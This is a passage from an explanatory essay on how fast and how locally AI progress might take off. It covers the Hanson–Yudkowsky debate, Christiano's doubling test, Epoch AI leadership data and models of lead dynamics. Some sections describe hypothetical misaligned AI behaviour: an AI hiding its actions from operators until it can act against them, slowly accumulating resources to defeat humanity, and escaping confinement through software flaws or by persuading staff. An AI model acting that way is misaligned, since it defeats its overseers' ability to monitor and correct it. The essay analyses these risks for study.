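2. Different designs make this harder. In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games, but not a ready-made piece of understanding to plug into a new program.
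3. Changes to a program's code have the same problem. An AI can modify itself much more easily than it can adapt the modification for an AI with a different design.
4. AIs able to translate such changes for one another would already be good enough to do AI research, and by then he expected the takeoff to have started.

Improvements would therefore stay inside the system that made them and compound there. Yudkowsky also doubted that the world would fill with specialized AIs that could match people only by working together. He compared this to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. An AI that could replace a biology researcher would need general abilities that would also let it learn many other jobs.

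Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always start in many incompatible forms and then converge. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars, for example, and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Visionaries in AI might prefer their own designs, but commercial developers would adopt standards to share improvements. He also thought an AI would need an enormous amount of accumulated content, and he called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

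Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right. Developers have converged on similar designs, as Hanson expected, and almost all leading language models are transformers. Ideas also spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published its own and described its training method. But the models are general, as Yudkowsky expected, and the same one can write code, translate text and summarize contracts. They also learned mostly from raw text, an approach Hanson had dismissed, although that text contains much of the human knowledge he thought an AI would have to inherit.

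Developers still can't easily cut a skill out of one model and paste it into another, so Yudkowsky's barrier exists. But they can often get around it by copying a whole model, using a published method, or training one model on another's answers.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether the output of the world economy as a whole completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also quotes his prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one.

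Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by current standards. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. Christiano expects a slow takeoff partly because people can usually build a worse version of a technology first, and that version is usually worth using. Many companies would then presumably have AI nearly as good as the first superintelligence.

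A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out how quickly AI would have to grow to fail the test. Suppose AI can do any work people do, so its output adds to theirs. Human output is 100 and grows 3% a year, while AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year at about the time AI output goes from 100 to 300, which raises the total from 200 to about 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1 and the total was about 90. Output more than doubled over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow.

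If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only about 12. World output would have grown by about a quarter in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. The commenter once put the chance of a fast takeoff in this sense at 30% and later raised it to 40–50%.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the test, Yudkowsky said he expected the economy to stay on its usual path until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He agreed that a slightly weaker system would come first, but he did not think it would matter much. An hour before Fermi's reactor started a chain reaction, it was close to being able to start one but was producing far less power than it would afterward. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave well, but one certain it could hide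 everything could act against them.

The second example shows how behaviour could change abruptly even if ability rises smoothly. But it assumes that only the operators are watching. In the world Christiano describes, other people would have AI systems nearly as capable and could use them to look for signs of trouble.

Neither doubling has happened, so Christiano's test is undecided. It is harder to pass if powerful AI is close. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2031, the four-year doubling would have to begin by January 2027, and growth would have to jump from 3% to an average of 19% almost at once. The test also does not measure locality. The economy could double in four years while one company owned most of the AI responsible, or it could jump to Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks while thousands of companies shared in the growth.

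### Who leads, and for how long

Data on individual models give more direct evidence on whether one system would outrun the rest. Epoch AI identified which models led its capabilities index between March 2023 and June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models have led since then, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

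According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead passed from one model to another 17 times after GPT-4, but it changed companies less often. For example, o1 took the lead from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, which had held it for 96 days, so OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI also appears to have led from December 2025 until at least the end of June 2026.

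Even so, its margin was small. The next table lists several developers' best scores by the end of June 2026, with the gap converted into months at the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | less than 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
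| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order of the top two means very little. Epoch counts even a tiny increase as a change of leader, and warns that some leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier analysis, and a gap of 8 points. At 15 points a year, 8 points of progress would take more than six months, so the lag in months depends a good deal on how it is calculated.

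So far this seems to fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, since no developer has pulled far ahead of its rivals. But Yudkowsky expected a breakaway only once an AI could improve itself without much human help, and that has not happened yet. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it could miss a large lead built by a company that had stopped releasing its best systems.

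### What a four-month lead is worth

The effect of a lag depends on whether progress is steady or accelerating. Suppose a follower reaches every level of software efficiency four months after the leader. If efficiency doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as efficient as the follower. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes only three quarters as long as the one before, the follower is still four months behind, but the leader's advantage grows beyond twofold and keeps growing.

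| Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage with steady progress | Leader's advantage with accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 8 | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 12 | 2 times | 5.3 times |
| 14 | 2 times | 14 times |
| 15 | 2 times | 48 times |

In month 15, the follower is where the leader was in month 11. The lag is still four months, but the leader has gone through more than five doublings in that time. A lag that hardly matters today could therefore become decisive even if the follower performs no worse than before.

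The equation behind the last column gives infinite efficiency in month 16, so progress has to slow before then, which helps the follower. If software could improve at most eightfold, the leader would reach the limit after a little over nine months. Its advantage would peak then at about threefold, and the follower would catch up four months later. The leader could keep its advantage only by using those four months to gain something that lasts, such as control of its rivals' computers.

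The lag can also change. A follower can catch up immediately, at least in software, by stealing the leader's model, and a leader can make itself harder to imitate by no longer releasing models. Chan and colleagues recommend, among other measures, a limit on how fast capabilities may rise. If every developer obeyed it, the limit would stop a lead from widening in this way.

### If no project pulls ahead

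Yudkowsky argued that people could lose out even if AI systems shared their improvements. An AI can adopt a better algorithm, but a human brain can't, because its neurons keep working the same way. He compared people in such an economy to "a country that no one can invest in".

Economists might answer with the law of comparative advantage. Even if one country is better at making everything, both countries gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well and they trade. Yudkowsky replied that the law leaves out the time and effort of dealing with a trading partner. If an AI could do a task in one minute but needed two minutes to explain it to a person and check the result, it would save time by doing the task itself, even if the person worked for free.

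People could still live well without jobs if they owned shares in the companies that ran the AI. Hanson's list includes this possibility, since competitors who own parts of one another have less to fear from losing. But income from shares lasts only as long as someone enforces the owners' rights. If AI systems ran the courts, the police and the banks, people would depend on those systems to keep paying them.

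### A small advantage, many times over

An AI could defeat humanity without exceeding it as humans exceed molecules. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay that describes recursive self-improvement as nothing extraordinary, argues that being slightly but consistently better at making decisions would be enough.

The essay's example is the team game Dota 2, where ratings run from 0 to about 14,000 and an average player has 2,000 or a little more. By the essay's estimate, every 1,500 points that one player gains triples the team's odds of winning an otherwise even game. An average player needs eight such gains to reach the top, which would raise the team's odds to 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. But eight gains are a large advantage. With only one, the odds are 3 to 1, so the weaker team still wins a quarter of the games.

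A slight advantage can be decisive when the gains from each contest carry over to the next. Suppose two sides each have 100 units of a resource and compete for one unit at a time. If one side has a 51% chance of winning each contest, it has about a 98% chance of eventually taking everything, though this takes nearly 5,000 contests on average.

The main objection is that the AI must have this advantage over all its opponents combined, who would have AI of their own. The essay requires the AI to be better than any combination of hostile humans, which is a much higher bar than being slightly better than one person. A new system would also start with very little. With one unit against 10,000 and the same 51% chance in each contest, it would lose everything about 96% of the time. Its chance of winning would be about a third with ten units, and back to 98% with 100. People would therefore be much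 safer if they noticed the contest before the AI had built up reserves. They might also be able to change the rules or refuse to play, which this calculation doesn't allow for.

### Goals and means

An enormous lead would not necessarily be harmful either. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that a mind more powerful than any other could be friendly if it did not kill people or tell them what to do, though he did not expect this by default. An AI with arbitrary goals might use the matter people depend on for something else, even without hostility. But the danger would then come from its goals, and its ability would determine how fully it achieved them.

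Harm also depends on what an AI's situation allows it to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that human extinction does not follow directly from advanced intelligence. For an AI acting on its own, the paper considers other factors, such as how freely the system can act, what it has access to, whether it can keep running, and how weak the safeguards are. Extinction would also require people to fail to stop the harm and then fail to survive or recover from it, so evidence that AI could cause a disaster is not evidence for every step.

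The paper compares what AI can do with how well people and institutions can monitor, restrain and interrupt it. By this comparison, a fairly limited system could be dangerous if it ran a power grid that nobody could operate without it, while a much more capable one might do little harm if it could only submit proofs for checking.

A sufficiently capable system might get around such limits by finding a flaw in the software that confines it or persuading an employee to give it access. Intelligence can't overcome every restriction, and an AI without a network connection can't talk to millions of people. But the further the system surpassed humans, the less its developers could trust restrictions they had designed themselves, and the more they would have to depend on its goals. They would need to get those goals right while they could still correct the system.
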